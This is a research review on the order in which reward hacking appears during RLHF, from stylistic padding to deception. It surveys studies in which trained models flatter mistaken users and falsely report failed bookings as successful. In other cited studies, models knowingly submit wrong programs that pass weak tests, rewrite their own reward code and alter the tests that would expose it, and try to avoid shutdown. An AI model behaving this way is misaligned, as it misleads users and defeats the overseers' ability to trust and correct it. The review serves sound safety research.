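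None of this shows that the policies knowingly deceive people. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from their policy's internal activity, using a method that had identified flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it. The method did little better than guessing on their policy. This result doesn't settle whether the policy represented its programs as wrong, because a detector can miss information that is present in a model.

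Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test, which helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of PPO. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards, so PPO alone was not enough to cause the large rise in accepted errors. On the reading task, approval rose only slightly or fell. The reward did not encourage better explanations, and judges often marked the unconvincing arguments as "unsure". On programming, judges became more confident and better calibrated.

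### Did longer answers mislead the judges?

Wen and colleagues do not compare answers of equal length, so length may have affected their reading results. In the open-access example, the trained policy's argument is about 50% longer than the earlier one. A reader with three minutes and a 5,000-token passage has less time to check each part of a longer argument, and long quotations can look like thorough research whether or not they are real. The reward learned from Chatbot Arena may also have favoured length directly, since Arena voters tend to prefer longer answers.

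A length-matched comparison would be easy to run with the same judgements. If judges still accepted the trained policy's wrong answers more often than earlier wrong answers of similar length, the answers' content or tone would have to explain the difference. If the gap disappeared, the policy might have learned mainly to write more, with more fabrications as a side effect. The judges would have accepted more errors in both cases, but the policy would have learned a different exploit in each.

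The programming run avoids this problem at the level of the reward, because extra lines of code earn nothing unless they help a program pass the two tests. But this also means the policy had no stylistic exploit to learn. It could earn more reward only by writing better programs or programs that worked just on simple inputs. The run can show that a policy learns to satisfy weak tests, but not whether it would have exploited length first if it could.

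The paper also doesn't report the KL divergence of the trained policies, so "ordinary" here describes the intended method (PPO with a plausible reward), not how far the policies moved from their starting point. They may have been near their optimum or well short of it.

### The dispute over the training set-up

The most serious challenge is that the RLHF set-up may not have been ordinary. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and argue that "major bugs" made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and may explain a significant portion of the findings. They corrected the bugs in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims.

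In one of the paper's tables, Wen and colleagues list the policy's input for the reading task as the question and answer options, and the task-specific reward model's input as those same items plus the policy's argument. Neither list includes the passage. If the lists are complete, the policy had to defend answers about a text it had not read, so it could supply evidence almost only by inventing it, and the reward model could not check quotations against the passage. The lists may be abbreviated, though, because some of the arguments quote what Wen and colleagues identify as real fragments of the passages.

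The critics' own evidence is limited. They attempted a replication in only one setting, and failing to find an effect in one corrected experiment doesn't show that the others would fail. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, describes its evidence that the corrections invalidate the findings as "not comprehensive".

They object mainly to the training. The judges may well have accepted more wrong answers from these policies, and the comparison run suggests the reward was largely responsible. But if bugs made that reward much easier to exploit than an ordinary one, the results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Until someone repeats the original study with a corrected set-up, human judges and a control for length, it can't refute the strict hypothesis on its own.

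### How often do reward models favour a mistaken user?

Evidence about sycophancy doesn't depend on those training runs. Shapira and colleagues' theorems predict that weak optimisation will make a policy more sycophantic wherever the reward model scores agreement above correction on average. To find out how often this happens, the researchers took public questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken view. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests the answer is yes. In others, the user challenges an answer the model has already given and asks whether it is sure.

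For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 128 replies, half with an instruction to support the user's view and half with an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored the replies with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models despite their different sizes.

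These reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward models' preference on a prompt predicted behaviour by applying best-of-n sampling to a separate model without preference training. As n grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others.

The increase occurred with only a small departure from the reference policy, since best-of-n stays within a few nats of it unless n is very large. This is the clearest evidence in this group that light optimisation can increase a form of misleading content, though the divergence can't be compared directly with that of a PPO run.

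Shapira and colleagues also compared the starting model with a publicly available version trained with PPO, and found that the PPO version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This is compatible with reward models favouring correction on most prompts, because agreement can rise more on the other prompts than it falls on those. For example, if agreement rises from 40 to 70 per cent on 35 per cent of prompts and falls from 30 to 20 per cent on the rest, the overall rate rises by 4 percentage points.

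The instruction to support the user may have made replies warmer or more assertive as well as more likely to agree, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the 30 to 40 per cent may therefore reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. If so, a policy could learn false agreement while exploiting tone, because the two tend to occur together in replies to a mistaken user.

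### Training on approval from users

RLHF usually relies on paid annotators, about whom the model has no information. Feedback from users is different because a conversation can reveal what a particular person wants to hear. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studies what a policy learns from such feedback. Carroll also criticised the Wen study, but his doubts about that experiment do not amount to a general doubt that models can learn to mislead.

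The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, kept the best-rated and worst-rated ones, and trained the model towards the best and away from the worst. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down label for each answer, not pairs of answers. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising, and evaluated the version with the highest reward.

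In one environment, the model had to book something for the user with a tool that always failed. The user could not see the error message and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when the user wanted to hear that these were acceptable. It also learned to leave out the risks when users asked for advice about a harmful action, and to endorse extreme political views that users already held.

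The original model had shown almost none of this behaviour, except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because KTO can reinforce only what the model produces. They suggest that training began by reinforcing small variations in acceptable replies, so the policy may have reached a rare behaviour through milder and more common ones. However, a few rounds may involve considerable optimisation, since each one includes new conversations and further training.

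The booking environment comes closer to knowing deception than the other cases. The failed tool call was in the model's context, some of the messages contained explicit warnings against giving false information, and the original model had responded to such errors appropriately. This is evidence that the trained model had the information it needed to recognise its claim as false. When the researchers let models write private reasoning before replying, some of it was consistent with deliberate manipulation. More often, the models used it to justify whatever behaviour training had rewarded, so the reasoning does not establish what the model represented as true.

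Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users in the therapy conversations respond well to honest advice. Only 2 per cent rewarded harmful replies, and notes on each user's history gave the model clues about which kind of user it was talking to. The model still learned to behave harmfully with that 2 per cent while treating the others appropriately. If it gave harmful replies to all of those users and to nobody else, a test on a random sample of users would find harmful replies in about 2 conversations out of 100, even though the policy had learned the exploit completely.

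Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did not help much, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Removing harmful conversations from the training data with another language model worked better in some settings. In the booking environment, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which looks less serious to a reviewer but still conceals the failure.

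The users were all simulated, and the researchers' instructions determined how they gave feedback. In the booking task, these users effectively penalised honesty, and no amount of length or formatting could fully offset that penalty. The experiments therefore show what a policy can learn when feedback strongly rewards misleading content, but not how often real feedback does so. The main results also measure harmful behaviour rather than length or formatting, so they don't show whether the policy's style changed before it began to lie.

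### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example from a commercial model with real users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Sycophancy here means more than agreeing with a false belief, and includes both tone and content.

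The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

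A modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the main reward falls by 0.5 points when the model agrees with a mistaken user, and the rating signal rises by 1 point. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the rating signal 0.2, agreeing lowers the total reward by 0.2 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, agreeing raises it by 0.1. Training would then favour sycophancy, even if the developers optimised no harder and neither signal had changed.

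OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and it had no test for sycophancy before deployment. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. But such trials measure preferences and thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so they partly measured the same signal that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of good advice would do well in both training and the trial.

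Some expert testers noticed a problem, but they were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy. People therefore noticed the style change first, but that doesn't show it came first in training. A warmer tone may have been an early sign of the same shift that made the model validate harmful ideas. Testers could notice the tone in any conversation, whereas bad validation appears only when a user brings up something that deserves disagreement.

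This account comes from OpenAI, which calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI does not report how often the updated model endorsed false claims or how far the policy had moved from its predecessor. Still, the episode shows that a routine update can make a model markedly more sycophantic, even when the developer is not studying deception or deliberately optimising to an extreme.

### What finished models can show about order

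These cases make the strict hypothesis hard to defend, even without the disputed experiment. Selection by ordinary public reward models increased agreement with mistaken users, and a company withdrew a routine product update because of the serious sycophancy it produced. Ordinary optimisation can therefore produce misleading content, at least in the form of false agreement. The case is weaker for invented evidence and sophisticated false arguments, because the main human study of these needs a corrected replication.

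A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true, in which both kinds of exploit appear in ordinary training but style changes earlier. Comparing a model before and after training can't test this. Two runs could both begin with answers of 100 tokens and a false positive rate of 40 per cent, and end with 200 tokens and 65 per cent. In one run, answers could reach their full length in the first fifth of training, before the false positive rate rises. In the other, length and the false positive rate could rise together from the first step. Only the first run would support the hypothesis, even though the finished policies could be identical.

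The sycophancy measurements come closer to showing which error appears first, because they vary the strength of selection. They show that sycophancy can increase early, but Shapira and colleagues do not report how length or formatting changed over the same values of n, so we cannot tell whether style increases even earlier. Even if it does, the finished policies in this section suggest that any style-only stage may end before developers normally stop training.

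## Do stylistic exploits come before deception within one training run?

Researchers can't tell from a finished policy which exploit came first, and results from the runs with a stronger KL penalty were inconsistent even for length alone. To find out when an exploit appears, they have to measure one policy at many points in its training. Some have done this for bad stylistic habits and others for cheating on programming tests, but apparently nobody has done it for style and deception in the same run. The clearest published statement of the order is in a survey.

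### A classification that reads like a timeline

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by researchers at Fudan University, divides exploits into four levels. At the feature level, a policy amplifies surface traits such as length or formatting. At the representation level, it skips the work a task requires, for example by guessing an answer and making up the reasoning. At the evaluator level, it exploits the blind spots of whatever scores its answers. At the environment level, it interferes with the tests, logs or tools that evaluators rely on.

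The survey's introduction orders these levels by time. Policies "first engage in" feature-level exploitation, "then evolve toward" the representation level, and reach the evaluator and finally the environment as optimisation pressure grows. But the section that defines the levels sorts exploits by their target and links escalation to a policy's capabilities. Training time, optimisation pressure and capability may not increase together. A very capable model might exploit its evaluator within the first few steps, and a weak one might never do so, however long it trained.

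The survey also assigns each level a typical setting. Feature-level exploits belong mainly to training on human or AI preferences, representation-level ones to reasoning and multimodal tasks, and environment-level ones to agents that use tools. Moving up the levels may therefore mean changing the task, since a chat model without tools can't tamper with a test at any stage of training. The survey later combines separate studies, with different models and rewards, into a progression from local shortcuts to strategic misbehaviour. In one of these studies, the researchers ordered the training so that milder exploits came before more serious ones.

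The survey offers a classification, and its chronology is only a hypothesis. Even if the chronology is right, policies need not go through a stage of purely stylistic exploitation, because the survey puts sycophancy at the feature level, next to verbosity. It treats arguments that support a user's mistake while suppressing the counterevidence as a deeper form of sycophancy than stock phrases of agreement, but even a short "you're right" in reply to a false belief misleads the user.

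### Habits that appeared during 200 steps of preference training

Baldo and colleagues come closest to establishing a chronology. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on two tasks. One was writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient, scored by a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The other was writing short stories, scored by a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories.

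For each task, Baldo and colleagues compared a run that used only the reward model with one that also used a growing list of penalties. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent answers with their scores, looked for bad habits among the higher-scoring ones, and could add one habit at a time to the list. A judge then checked every new answer against the list, and each penalty that applied lowered the answer's score by 0.5 points. The researchers recorded when each penalty was added, so the list also serves as a log of habits.

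The table lists all 35 penalties and the step at which each was introduced. A penalty counts as style if its description concerns length, layout, wording or tone, and as content if the fault is in the answer's claims, topic or plot.

| Steps | Counselling: style | Counselling: content | Stories: style | Stories: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | Convoluted questions (15); unrequested science (25); long restatements (30); several questions at once (37); filler openings (47) | Telling people what they have realised (5) | Garbled text (15); excessive length (25, again at 45); length with a repeated plot (30); drawn-out epilogues (50) | Pseudo-profound dialogue (10); cosmic stakes (40) |
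| 51–100 | Reasons for suggesting a tool (57); commentary on the conversation (62); hedged observations (87); menus of options (97) | Turning to the future unprompted (72) | Dialogue as philosophical lecture (55); a line of the prompt as refrain (90) | World as metaphor (85); opponents who convert at once (95); society-wide transformation (100) |
| 101–150 | Mini-lectures (102); hedged questions (112); elaborate mirroring (117) | None | None | Changing names (110); twists that excuse the hero (135) |
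| 151–200 | Dashes everywhere (152); explaining a technique (162); lecture before a proposal (177); repeated reassurance (182); over-detailed instructions (187) | Promising that an exercise is no burden (167) | Official documents in the text (175); chains of revelations (180) | None |

Style does not clearly come first. In both tasks, the earliest entry concerns content. By step 100, the counselling log contained 9 of its 17 style penalties and 2 of its 3 content penalties, and the story log contained 6 of its 8 style penalties and 5 of its 7 content penalties. A few entries could be classified differently, such as garbled text, which is more a generation failure than a style. But moving two or three would not produce a clear order.

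However, most of the content faults in the stories are weak plotting, not deception. Only two of the 35 habits come close to misleading content. At step 5, the counselling policy was telling people that they had made progress or reached an insight before they had said so. At step 167, it was assuring them that an exercise would be no burden. Neither entry records a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted, so the start of deception cannot be dated from the log.

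The log might also have missed deception. Five of the counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or how a technique works. Their descriptions cover whether the explanations are present and how long they are, but not whether they are true. If the policy had invented a research finding, the log could have recorded it as padding.

The search itself favoured finding stylistic exploits. The second model's instructions mentioned "superficial tricks" and listed inflated length, multiple questions, formulaic openings and closings, and templated structure as typical patterns. Each new penalty also needed evidence from at least two prompts, and each search covered 32 answers, two for each of 16 prompts. Assuming the model noticed every instance, a habit found in 10 per cent of answers would meet this requirement in about 84 per cent of searches. A habit found in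 1 per cent would meet it in only 4 per cent of searches, which would take about 125 steps on average. False claims are also harder to recognise as a repeated habit because they change with the topic, while a filler opening looks the same in every conversation.

The log records when each habit was discovered, not when it began. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" reached about 60 per cent in the run without penalties, and it rose in the same way in the penalised run until a penalty explicitly covered the habit. The penalty for filler openings, which gives "Okay, so" as an example, entered the log at step 47, when the habit was already spreading. The list of penalties could grow by only one entry every five steps, so even habits that emerged together would appear in the log one after another.

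Each penalty changed what the policy did next. Unrequested explanations may have repeated entries because the policy found new forms of the habit after an old form lost reward. Without the penalties, these habits might have appeared in a different order.

The policy already had some habits when the run began. The model had been through post-training and, for counselling, further fine-tuning on suitable replies. By the end of the unpenalised counselling run, the average reply contained more than four of the logged habits, almost three times as many as at the start. That implies roughly one and a half per reply before the run began, so some entries in the log may be old habits that the second model took time to detect.

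The unpenalised counselling run offers separate evidence that late exploitation was mostly stylistic. Baldo and colleagues tested its checkpoints on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counselling conversations scored from 1 to 6. Between the best checkpoint and the last quarter of training, the reward kept rising, but the score for natural, unformulaic communication fell by 0.77 points and the score for clinical accuracy and competence fell by only 0.12. However, the language model that judged these conversations might not detect a plausible false claim, and the comparison covers only the period after the peak, so it can't show which exploit started first.

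One of the final replies also has a fault that none of the penalties cover. A man says he met his wife after her dental appointment and they had ice cream, and the policy asks what she was like "on that first date". This looks like a misreading rather than a deception, but someone checking only for style would miss it.

The sequence also changed with the reward. Baldo and colleagues retrained the counselling reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that favoured replies without the listed habits. In the next run, the second habit logged was excessive brevity, and the fourth was praising people for their insight. In a separate run with multi-turn conversations, unearned praise was the third. Praise counts as sycophancy here only if it endorses something false, but its early appearance counts against a simple sequence in which length and formatting exploits must end before others begin.

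### Unknowing exploitation before knowing exploitation

A study of programming shows a clearer order, though for a different pair of behaviours. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on an incomplete set of tests. The reward was the share of those tests that the model's program passed. They used a complete set, kept out of training, to measure whether the program worked.

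They took the programs that scored at least 80 per cent on the incomplete tests and sorted them by their scores on the complete tests. Robust programs scored at least 80 per cent again, narrow programs between 10 and 80 per cent, and hacks less than 10 per cent. A narrow program can be an honest attempt that fails on less common inputs, whereas a hack earns its reward while failing nearly the whole task.

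Robust programs were the most common early in training. Narrow programs then increased, followed by hacks. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent, while the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86 per cent. Beigi and colleagues date sustained hacking from about step 164, when hacks first made up at least a quarter of programs in two consecutive evaluations. The share of hacks eventually approached 65 per cent.

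The researchers examined the model's reasoning about a fixed set of hacks at different checkpoints. At step 40, it treated 82 per cent of them as correct solutions and acknowledged that 11 per cent were wrong. By step 80, the figures were 53 and 34 per cent, and by step 200 they were 14 and 74 per cent. Since the hacks stayed the same, the change must come from the model's assessment of them.

A model may recognise a hack in a test set without having recognised its own hacks as it submitted them. But the paper gives direct evidence of knowing exploitation in at least one case. At step 140, the model wrote in its reasoning that its program did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, and it submitted the program anyway.

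In this sequence, the policy exploited the evaluator unknowingly at first and knowingly later. This is not a shift from style to deception, because even the early hacks were misleading content: wrong programs that the evaluator accepted. As in the programming run by Wen and colleagues, the reward depended only on test results, so the policy had no stylistic exploit to try first.

Beigi and colleagues also asked each checkpoint whether fixed programs were correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept them, and how they might pass despite being wrong. Scores on these questions crossed a fixed threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103 respectively, all before sustained hacking. The scoring rewards a clear and well-argued verdict without requiring it to be right, so step 27 marks when the model began to take a position on correctness. This is consistent with the model still considering 82 per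 cent of hacks correct at step 40.

The dates also depended on the method of measurement. Measurements of the model's internal activity put the same three abilities at about steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly earlier than direct questions did. The model's ordinary reasoning was less informative than either method. In about a third of the cases where direct questions showed that the model understood how a wrong program could pass, its ordinary reasoning showed no sign of that understanding. If researchers counted bullet points to detect style but relied on written reasoning to detect deception, style could seem to come first simply because it was easier to detect.

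Model size also matters. By the end of training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters put hacks in 8 per cent of its programs, and one with 7 billion did so in 48 per cent. An experiment on a very small model might therefore find plenty of padding and little deception because the model was not capable of anything more elaborate.

Earlier training can also make a policy exploit a flawed reward sooner. Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was already hacking to a reward based on the complete tests, and hacks fell to 3 per cent. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. The order and timing of exploits in an already post-trained model, like the one Baldo and colleagues used, may therefore partly reflect unrecorded rewards from earlier training.

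These results come from programming tasks with weaknesses that the researchers knew in advance. They show that misleading content and knowing deception can appear at different times in training, but they don't show when stylistic exploits would appear relative to either.

### How far the training recipe moves the onset

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, provide evidence on how stable a date such as step 164 is. They collected 325 programming runs under 33 training recipes, where a recipe is the starting model together with choices such as prompt order, learning rate and the number of answers per prompt. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the reward.

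Exploitation began at very different points when the same starting model was trained with different recipes. It tended to begin earlier when training used more answers per prompt or started with the easiest problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that easy-first training leaves the hard problems until late, when few correct answers remain to compete with an exploit. They also used a simulator to select four prompt orders that they had designed to delay exploitation. With these orders, exploitation took 96.6 per cent more steps to begin, on average, than with four baseline orders.

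The simulator tracks the probability that the policy will answer each training prompt correctly, exploit it or do something else, and learns how a reward for an answer to one prompt changes behaviour on others. After being fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3 per cent across eight recipes. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5 per cent.

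That second figure shows the risk of relying on small samples. If padding appeared at step 100 in one team's run and false claims appeared at step 120 in another team's similar run, random variation could easily explain the gap. Measuring both in the same run removes much of this problem, because anything that speeds up the whole run makes both appear earlier.

Deng and colleagues also found that a higher rate of exploitation at the start did not always mean an earlier onset. In one of their two environments, a rarer kind of failure came to dominate training although a more common kind was available. This limits the argument from base rates, which concerns the first small changes. Deng and colleagues measured when exploitation made up more than half of all answers, and by then training had reinforced the exploit many times.

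The training recipe could even change whether stylistic exploits or deception comes first. A behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of answers appears in only about 15 per cent of groups of 16, but in about 47 per cent of groups of 64. Larger groups would therefore raise the chance of sampling rare false claims much more than the chance of sampling padding. Nobody has tested this, since the *SimHack* runs did not measure style.

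### Studies that measure part of the sequence

Several other studies provide parts of the missing comparison. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) measures sycophancy, answer length and cheating on programming tests, but each in a separate scenario with its own task, so the times at which they appear can't be compared directly.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) measures one kind of deception at successive steps of reinforcement learning, by testing versions of OpenAI's o3-mini on questions that require tools the model cannot access. Deception increased in a model that learned to exploit its programming tests and decreased in the baseline model, so it need not be a later stage of all training. Determining whether stylistic exploits came first would also require the length and formatting of the answers at the same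 steps.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) is a study of honesty that also examines style. GPT-4o scored batches of answers for odd text and templated structure, and the paper reports the results by model size. Nearly every answer from the smallest Qwen model opened with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase such as "I must disclose", and many of these answers were truthful. The paper suggests that the model had learned a phrase that earned reward regardless of content. A strong stylistic exploit can therefore exist alongside honest answers, but comparing model sizes does not show whether stylistic exploits or deception came first in any of the models.

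*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses an internal measure, tracking three concepts in a model's activity throughout training: taking illegitimate shortcuts, deliberately misleading an evaluator and being aware of automated evaluation. The researchers derived each concept from pairs of sentences that differ in the concept but have similar length and phrasing, which helps keep style out of the deception measure. They chose sentences unrelated to programming so that the measure would not just respond to code. The shortcut concept covers a form of cheating, so length and formatting would still need to be counted separately.

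None of these studies appears to measure length, formatting, sycophancy and false claims in the same policy as it trains.

### A test that could settle the order

A decisive experiment would track one policy as it trains against one reward model, and repeat the run with several random seeds. The reward model should be trained on ordinary human comparisons, and the reference policy should have had no earlier preference training. The prompts should pose questions with known answers, so that researchers can identify errors, and ask for explanations, so that style has room to change. Some prompts should include a user's mistaken opinion.

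The policy would answer the same held-out prompts at every saved checkpoint. Researchers would record the length, formatting and assertiveness of each answer, separately for right and wrong answers. They would also measure agreement with mistaken users and check factual claims and citations against sources. People with limited time would judge the answers at some checkpoints, to show whether wrong answers were becoming more convincing. Asking a neutral version of each question would help establish whether the model represented an answer as wrong.

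Before training, researchers should estimate how much stylistic features and false claims each increase reward. If the reward model gives no advantage to false claims, their absence from the run wouldn't show whether a policy learns stylistic exploits before deception when both increase reward.

Researchers should plot every feature against KL divergence as well as training steps, but KL divergence cannot replace the separate measurements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that KL divergence combines all changes in the policy into one number regardless of their meaning, so a policy can exploit a rare feature while barely changing that number. For example, shifting a normal distribution of lengths by half a standard deviation gives a KL divergence of 0.125 nats, while tripling the share of answers with invented evidence from 1 to 3 per cent gives only about 0.013.

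The hardest requirement to meet is equal statistical power to detect each change. In the earlier hypothetical example, where the reward is 0.5 per standard deviation of length and 2 for fabricated evidence, both features start to change as soon as optimisation begins. Suppose researchers compare 1,000 answers from the reference policy with 1,000 from a checkpoint, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change at the 5 per cent significance level. They could detect the increase in length at a tilt strength of about 0.25, but could not detect the increase in fabrication until about 0.5, when the share of answers containing fabricated evidence had risen from 1 to 2.7 per cent. Length would therefore seem to have increased first, even though it had not.

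Detecting fabrication at a tilt strength of 0.25 would require about 5,000 answers from each policy, assuming a perfect check for invented evidence. If the check caught only 80 per cent of inventions and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of clean answers, the number would rise to about 19,000. Researchers could instead choose prompts on which the reference policy fabricates more often, but training on those prompts would also make fabrication emerge earlier. They should therefore use such prompts only for evaluation and keep the training prompts unchanged.

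They also need to define onset before looking at the results, because the choice of measure can reverse the order, as it did in the antibiotics example. One safeguard would be to calculate both the reward gained from each feature and the growth in its odds. For length, these would be the odds that an answer is longer than the reference median. The experiment would support an order only if both measures agreed on it.

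Each seed would then show whether stylistic exploits or misleading content began first. If the order were random, nine or more of ten seeds would agree on either order only about 2 per cent of the time. Eight or more would agree about 11 per cent of the time, which is too often to be convincing. A feature that never reaches its threshold in a run should be recorded as having no observed onset, not as starting at the final step.

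Two variations would make the result easier to interpret. In one, researchers would reward true correctness to see which style changes occur even without an evaluator error. In the other, they would remove the reward for length and formatting. If misleading content then appeared earlier, that would suggest that stylistic exploits had delayed it by offering an easier source of reward.

The scale is manageable. Testing 20 checkpoints with 5,000 answers each would take 100,000 answers per seed, about as many as Baldo and colleagues generated in 200 training steps. Ten seeds would take a million answers, while the *SimHack* dataset has more than 19 million. Human judgements would cost more, so they would have to cover a smaller sample.

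Part of the work needs no new training. Baldo and colleagues could apply their full list of criteria to every saved checkpoint of the unpenalised runs, which would show when each habit spread without the penalties. Deng and colleagues recorded the text of answers at every step and plan to release the data. Other researchers could use it to check whether answers changed in length or layout before exploitation took over, although those runs did not directly reward changes in style.

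## Does learning a harmless exploit make a deceptive one more likely?

Stylistic exploits might come before deception only because they are easier to learn, in which case the policy would have learned to mislead just as readily without them. Alternatively, learning to pad answers might make a model more likely to learn worse behaviour. This causal view appears in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, which describes verbosity, sycophancy and invented reasoning as local shortcuts that "set the stage" for strategic misalignment.

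Researchers can't distinguish between the two explanations using a timeline of a single run. Comparing it with a run that doesn't reward length would help. If padding is a cause of deception, deception should appear later or less often in the second run.

A model can learn deceptive exploits without first learning stylistic ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with files and tools that left room for cheating. DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated most, in 13.9 per cent of runs, although DeepSeek had trained it by reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model, mainly on problems with checkable answers and not on people's preferences. In one run, when asked to train a classifier, it read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never loaded the classifier, and submitted made-up performance figures with an empty file. DeepSeek-V3,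 which has the same architecture and pretraining, cheated in only 0.6 per cent of runs, but the two models differ in all of their later training, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

### Training on small exploits

Denison and colleagues looked for a causal effect in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They built a series of training environments with increasingly serious exploits. In the early ones, a model could earn reward by flattery or by echoing a user's politics. Later, it could alter a checklist to hide unfinished tasks. A final environment, held out of training, gave it access to the code that calculated the model's reward.

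After the full curriculum, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

A rate of 0.14 per cent is low, but the comparison model's true rate was probably below 0.003 per cent. The runs by Baldo and colleagues used 512 answers per training step. With that many answers, about half of all steps would contain an attempt that training could reinforce at a rate of 0.14 per cent, compared with about one step in 65 at 0.003 per cent.

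However, the designers set the order of the stages and trained the model on each in turn, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy would move from flattery to tampering on its own. It also can't show how much the flattery contributed, since altering a checklist already resembles altering a reward. Retraining the model not to exploit the early environments reduced the tampering without eliminating it, which suggests some causal effect. But the curriculum had no stage for length or formatting, and its mildest exploit, sycophancy, already counts as misleading content when the user is wrong.

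Taylor and colleagues (2025) used milder material in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuning models on more than a thousand short, low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The example answers exploited the scoring method instead of doing the task well. Afterwards, the models exploited scoring rules in new tasks, preferred graders who knew less, and wrote reward functions that gave themselves high scores. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down.

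According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the study found that the exploits spread to unfamiliar and more serious cases, but that only some models became misaligned in other ways.

Some of these exploits would look like style in isolation, but the training conversations show an assistant gaming a measure. In RLHF, a policy that learns to pad its answers gets higher scores for longer ones, and nothing marks the extra words as a trick. Taylor and colleagues' models also copied exploits from examples, whereas an RLHF policy has to discover them. The study is good evidence that recognisable cheating can spread to other behaviour, but much weaker evidence that padding can.

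### Teaching a model what reward models like

A model that Anthropic built for an exercise in detecting hidden objectives comes closer to RLHF. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues continued pretraining Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 synthetic documents. The documents imitated blog posts, company memos and paper abstracts, and described a fictional Oxford study of 52 errors that reward models make. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning, and held out the other five.

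According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to responses that add chocolate to any kind of recipe, use camelCase variable names in Python, put a country's population in brackets after its name, or include needless decimals, as in "August has 31.0 days". They give lower scores to health advice that suggests seeing a doctor.

About half of the errors (26 of 52) are stylistic, counting code conventions, notation, wording, layout and tone as style, though several could be classified either way. Most of the rest add irrelevant material or change the advice, and a few could hurt somebody. None of the errors is a preference for length itself.

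The held-out errors were just as mixed. Reward models supposedly favoured a colour word in Spanish answers, compliments in Chinese ones, extra verses about the requested poem, no mention of climate change in discussions of the environment, and a reminder in legal discussions to call the police about crimes. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the chance, and how often it discussed reward-model errors when pressed to reveal its motives.

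| Stage of training | Trained errors exploited | Held-out errors exploited | Discussed the errors under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% | Not reported |
| After the synthetic documents | 21% | 20% | 42% |
| After example answers | 33% | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% | 3% |

Exploitation of the held-out errors more than doubled after the documents stage, although the researchers had never rewarded it. The increase depended on the knowledge planted by the documents, since models that skipped them but received the rest of the training exploited these errors substantially less. The model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models scored highly, not only to repeat the habits that training had reinforced.

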